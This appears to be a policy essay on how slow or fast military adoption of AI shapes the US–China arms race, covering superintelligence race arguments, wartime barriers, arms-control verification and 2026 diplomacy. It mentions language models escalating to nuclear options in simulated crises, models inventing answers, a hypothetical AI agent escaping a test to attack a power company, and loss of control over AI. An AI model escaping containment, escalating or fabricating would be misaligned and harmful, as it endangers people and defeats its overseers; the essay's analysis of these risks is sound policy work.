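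The Gulf War is also an odd example to use in arguing that bureaucracy hardly matters, because the coalition won with equipment it had already bought and crews who had trained on it. A 20-year lead that existed only in American laboratories would not have helped the coalition fight Iraqi tanks.

Hacking is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case because it needs the least adoption, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests. New drones and missile defences would need factories, tests and people willing to rely on them. AI could speed up all of these, but the attack he imagines would also have to work the first time, against systems the attacker could never fully test it on.

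### Horowitz's three assumptions

If a government believed Aschenbrenner and thought its rival was about to win, it might consider attacking first. Horowitz thinks a first strike would make sense only if AGI were a finish line, second place were worthless and the rival's progress were visible. He told ChinaTalk why he doubts all three.

He points out that people keep redefining AI, because once a machine can do something, they tend to call it programming. They could still be arguing in 15 years about whether anyone had reached the finish line. An attacker would also have to be "almost absolutely certain" that it couldn't catch up, and probably that the winner could cancel out its nuclear weapons. Governments also may not get good enough intelligence in time to know what to hit.

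His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, accepted the doubts about the finish line and visibility. As evidence he cited DeepSeek, which followed American companies within months, but this instead suggests that second place is worth something.

Slow military adoption would weaken two of these beliefs. If armed forces take years to turn a breakthrough into usable power, then reaching it first doesn't win the race, and the side in second place has time to catch up. Slow adoption wouldn't change how easily each side can see the other's progress.

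Horowitz was discussing an attack in peacetime, which he considers almost unprecedented. Doubts that would prevent such an attack do much less to discourage ordinary spending on AI.

### Is slower safer?

Experts also disagree about whether slowness would be good for stability. In the collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is mostly in a long period before AGI when governments don't know what their rivals can do. She would prefer fast progress that others can observe through published tests and computing power. If she is right, a long delay between a breakthrough and its military use could also be dangerous, because each side would spend years guessing how far the other had got. Kreps follows Jervis in expecting both sides to assume the worst, whereas the argument that delay calms the race assumes they would underestimate each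 other.

Brundage takes nearly the opposite view, that speed itself causes accidents and crises. But he doesn't expect militaries to stay slow. He accepts that procurement, caution and a preference for human control may delay the use of AI in national security, but predicts that competition will make the disadvantages of delay "intolerable". There is little evidence for this forecast, although the Pentagon's acceleration strategy, issued a few months later, fits it quite well.

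Kreps and Brundage also expect advanced AI at very different times. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On Brundage's timetable, a military that takes ten years to adopt a technology would not finish adopting the AI of 2027 until 2037, long after better systems had replaced it.

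James Fearon's paper in the same collection offers the most support for doubting that a lead in AI could be decisive. He argues that even a huge lead wouldn't let one nuclear power safely disarm another, because the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network. If he is right, a country that is behind in AI would still be safe from invasion. But Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so they could still act on a mistaken fear that a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons.

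Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and not resisting afterwards in a way that does unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that an American government with a lead would use it to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

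Slow military adoption could ease the fear of losing to a rival and perhaps reduce the risk of war. It would do very little to prevent a loss of control of AI, because that could happen inside a company that had never sold anything to an army. Rendall and his co-authors worry that companies in a hurry will cut safety work, and slow adoption by the Pentagon doesn't make those companies slow down.

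### How much slow adoption matters

The effect of slow military adoption is largest in the contest over fielded systems and gets weaker further from it.

| Contest | Effect of slow military adoption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in ordinary military units | Large | Units need equipment, training and doctrine |
| Military spending on AI | Moderate | A slow rival weakens the case for big programmes, but not for cheap precautions |
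| Hacking and codebreaking | Small for the attacker, harmful for the defender | A small team can attack, but a whole organisation has to make repairs |
| Frontier models | Small | Customers, investors and economic rivalry drive it |
| Superintelligence | Large if its advantages arrive gradually, very small if hacking alone could decide a war | Drones and missile defences need adoption, and hacking needs little |

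Officials consider these contests together when they decide what to prepare for. In the earlier insurance example, preparing cost 8 and a surprise cost 100, so preparing was worthwhile if the chance of a surprise was above 8 percent. Preparing is still worthwhile for an official who is completely sure that ordinary PLA units will be slow to adopt AI, but who sees a 10 percent chance that a hacking team or a sudden superintelligence could do the same damage without them.

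But racing to superintelligence differs from ordinary insurance because it can cause a disaster as well as prevent one. If racing added a 3 percent chance of losing control of the AI, and that also meant a loss of 100, the total expected loss from racing would rise from 8 to 11. A 10 percent chance of a surprise, with an expected loss of 10, would no longer justify it. Rendall and his co-authors think losing control could mean human extinction, which would make the expected loss from racing far higher. The same official could therefore reasonably hurry to replace weak cryptography but refuse to race to superintelligence.

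## Can slow adoption be relied on in a crisis, or secured by agreement?

Slow adoption would be most reassuring if it lasted through a crisis, when each side fears the other most. But Steckler expects a total war with a country as strong as China to remove most of the Pentagon's eight peacetime barriers to adoption.

### What a total war would change

In a war, political obstacles would probably disappear first, since few members of Congress would argue over individual items in the defence budget in the opening weeks. Bureaucratic obstacles would disappear soon after. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor and gave it broad power to redirect American industry. Military culture would take longer to change, because commanders tend to keep familiar weapons until combat proves them wrong. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted the small drones that pilots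 steer through a video headset, but their army now depends on them.

The hardest technical problems and some shortages would remain. The United States can't yet make enough of its own batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip, and Steckler doubts that wartime urgency could make up for years of missing investment. Units would also still need time to learn. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. Although the F-16 is a proven aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for its survival, the first jets didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months, with crashes along the way, before they could fly them consistently.

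This judgement rests on a handful of past wars, and the United States hasn't fought a total war since 1945. If it is roughly right, it weakens the calming argument. The barriers that would survive are mostly physical, so they would hold back drones much more than targeting software or hacking tools. They would also mostly slow the United States. Chinese factories already make the batteries and motors, so in a long war the United States might stay slow at building drones while China sped up. In the simple model of leads, a large difference in speed produces the largest gaps. The PLA would still face some obstacles, such as its shortage of advanced chips and its dual command system, but nobody has published a study of Chinese wartime adoption comparable to Steckler's.

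### How fast Ukraine moved

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year. In October 2024 he said that it had already ordered 1.5 million that year and could make 4 million annually. Zelensky had good reason to advertise these numbers, but they are consistent with the army's later use of about 9,000 drones a day, or roughly 3.3 million a year.

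Ukraine also sped up approval and training, and it now has more than thirty training centres for drone pilots. A soldier told Steckler that his side didn't worry about systems that failed: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude would be reckless for software that chooses targets across a whole front.

So a country at war can go from scepticism to millions of drones in less than three years. But Ukraine had advantages that the United States might lack. Volunteers had been flying drones against Russian-backed forces since 2014, and manufacturers could buy Chinese parts, which Ukraine still hasn't completely replaced. Three years may also be too long, since a war over Taiwan could be decided much sooner.

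The war in Ukraine increased drone production far more than it advanced autonomy. Autonomy is one way to counter jamming, but a growing number of Ukrainian units use a simpler method and connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. Fitting AI software to handmade and mass-produced drones still takes hours of engineering work, and soldiers in desperate need often adopted cables because they worked at the time.

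### The stored-up gap

AI models keep improving whether or not armed forces use them. If a military puts off adopting them for years, it builds up a gap between what the technology can do and what its units know how to use. In a crisis, its leaders will be tempted to close that gap all at once.

If models advance by one generation a year and a military absorbs only half a generation a year, it will be three generations behind after six years. To catch up within the next six months, it would have to absorb three and a half generations, counting the progress made in the meantime, at 14 times its usual pace. It could skip the older models and install the newest one, but its staff would still need the experience they would have gained from the older ones, such as learning which mistakes to look for.

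Rushing weapons into service has gone badly before, even when they were simpler than AI systems. The United States hurried the B-29 bomber into production before it finished testing the plane, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, marines had to fight with an early M-16 rifle that often failed.

A language model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, which makes its errors harder to notice than a jammed rifle. Kane and Chaudhry worry that officers will defer to fluent recommendations that come with exact coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94 percent of the time. Models have improved since that 2025 test, but users always know the least about the newest one.

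Some faults may appear only in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases most of them chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These simulations are very different from decision-making in a real headquarters, and the models are now old. Still, a military would want to look for this kind of fault before a crisis, and it wouldn't have time to do so if it bought AI in a hurry.

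Steady adoption in peacetime is the obvious way to make a rush less likely. An organisation that adopts AI gradually can train its own experts, test each use before depending on it and learn from small failures. One that waits may have to buy whatever is available from companies that know far more about the product than it does.

But adopting AI too hastily has its own dangers. A rival may see it as a threat and speed up in turn, and large government orders would draw more investment into AI, leaving less time to make the most dangerous systems safe. This trade-off is a problem for the argument that slow adoption calms the arms race. If the Pentagon holds off, China has less to fear this year, but a sudden rush to adopt becomes more likely later. Steady adoption makes a panicked rush less likely but gives Chinese planners something they can cite as a threat every year.

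Some measures help with both problems. Hiring people who can test models lets a military adopt useful tools sooner and reject bad ones. Governments could also prepare emergency teams of AI experts to join an agency in a crisis, so that it doesn't have to recruit them first. American policy has so far put more effort into speed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires rapid deployment and also lists reliability and control among its aims. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum doesn't make any office responsible for checking reliability and control, or fund that work.

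### Barriers worth keeping

Steckler would keep some barriers. He argues that if equipment is fielded before it is ready, soldiers either won't use it or will get hurt. He would rebuild the Pentagon's testing staff and have specialists attack its autonomous systems as an enemy would, for instance by fooling their sensors or corrupting their training data.

He also wants people to keep authority over the use of force. Handing it carelessly to machines would probably make force easier to use and help a crisis escalate. He makes an exception for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down a missile heading for a city, where people could die if the system waited for a person to decide. He admits that defense is hard to separate from offense, since a unit that attacks to push back an invader could be described as doing either.

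The table shows his forecast for a total war and whether each barrier also protects anyone. The last column goes a little beyond what he says.

| Barrier | In a total war | Does it also protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Falls almost at once | Sometimes, by exposing waste |
| Bureaucracy | Falls quickly | Partly, through minimum standards |
| Culture | Falls after early setbacks | Sometimes, when the new tool is bad |
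| Testing | Shrinks to a minimum | Yes |
| Human approval | Loosens if leaders choose | Yes |
| Training and doctrine | Mostly remains | Yes |
| Technical limits | The hardest remain | Only by accident |
| Industrial shortages | The worst remain | Only by accident |

Leaders can weaken testing and human approval, the two most deliberate safeguards, by signing an order, but they can't end a shortage of batteries that way. Most of the delays that would last through a crisis are therefore ones that nobody would choose for safety.

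### Why inspection is so hard

The United States and China could try to secure slow adoption by agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why governments seldom reach arms control agreements, even though both sides would save money. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is keeping its word, but what it sees may also help it attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to catch cheating but limited enough to be safe for the side being inspected.

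Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed access to the organisations that kept Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq would have had reason to fear that access even if it had been hiding nothing, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam's security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between verification and security in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War.

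An instrument can sometimes solve this problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors could use it to determine only which of the two missiles was present, without taking the missile apart.

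It is hard to imagine such a detector for software, and software also makes both halves of the trade-off worse. Suppose the two countries agreed that no targeting program may fire without a person's approval. To check, a Chinese inspector would have to examine the American program and the network it runs on. The inspector would then know what American sensors can recognise and could work out how to fool them, but would know only what the program did that day. An engineer could remove the approval step overnight, or keep a second copy without it. China would need permanent access to be sure, which would be even more dangerous for the United States.

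Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas methods for looking inside an AI model don't yet give conclusive evidence that all experts in the field would accept. Companies rather than governments develop most AI, and models may change a good deal while diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come. Nuclear arms control is also weak, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

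An agreement to adopt AI slowly would be even harder to verify than a limit on one program, because each side would have to show that thousands of units weren't learning to use AI. Limits on hardware are more promising because satellites can detect large drones and new data centres, though counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show who uses them.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment so far, and also the narrowest. They set up no inspections and probably didn't need any, because neither leader had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement's main effect was to show each side that the other saw the danger too, which has some value.

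Other talks had been going badly. In September 2025 Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, told Wiblin that the two governments were "barely talking at all". The United States usually wanted talks more, so China could suspend them when it was angry and ask for something in return for resuming them. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who specialised in handling Americans. Toner said many American diplomats also remembered Xi's 2015 promise to President Obama that China would stop stealing companies' secrets. The theft is generally thought to have resumed within months.

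Relations improved in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Hegseth became the first defence secretary to accompany a president to China, though he apparently had no separate meeting with his Chinese counterpart, according to the think tank CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*. In Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

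The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced the statement most relevant to military AI. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account is vaguer and mentions no military commitment. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

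Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither country has accepted any limit on how fast its military adopts AI.

The two militaries are talking again, but apparently not much about AI. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), doesn't either, although it quotes a spokesman on avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". A Pentagon director and a senior colonel led the delegations. Neither has the authority to commit their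 country to an agreement, though they can prepare one.

### Modest measures

Neither side is likely to open its software to the other, so Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. The two governments have begun to discuss a few of these measures.

Sharing testing standards would reveal relatively little, because a country can explain how it checks a model for a tendency to escalate without handing over the model. If both militaries ran such checks, both would be safer, even if neither could verify the other's results. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests might also speed up adoption, because officers are quicker to use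 what they trust. That would speed up the race but make accidents less likely, which is probably a good trade.

An incident channel would be most useful if an AI system did something its owners hadn't ordered. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, it would look like an attack to officials in Beijing, and a quick call might persuade them to wait. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can prevent an arms race even without trust, but that result is fragile. It also isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) or who would staff it (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

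China may also not answer a call in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A channel that technical staff used every month for small matters might be more likely to stay open during a political quarrel than one reserved for emergencies.

Published limits on use are easy to adopt and may change little. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Steckler says the wording is deliberately loose. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness. Central Command used Claude and Maven to produce about 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every 86 seconds. People were involved throughout, so the campaign would presumably have met Bessent's standard. A stricter rule could set a minimum time for a person to examine each target,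 or set out what that person must be able to check. This would preserve some useful slowness, but the other side could not verify compliance.

Rules about visible behaviour avoid much of this problem, because a captain can measure the distance to an approaching drone without knowing anything about its software. The two militaries already have such rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and at talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November they reviewed how well each had followed them, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). They could add rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft, such as how close one may come to a crewed ship and how it should signal that no one is aboard.
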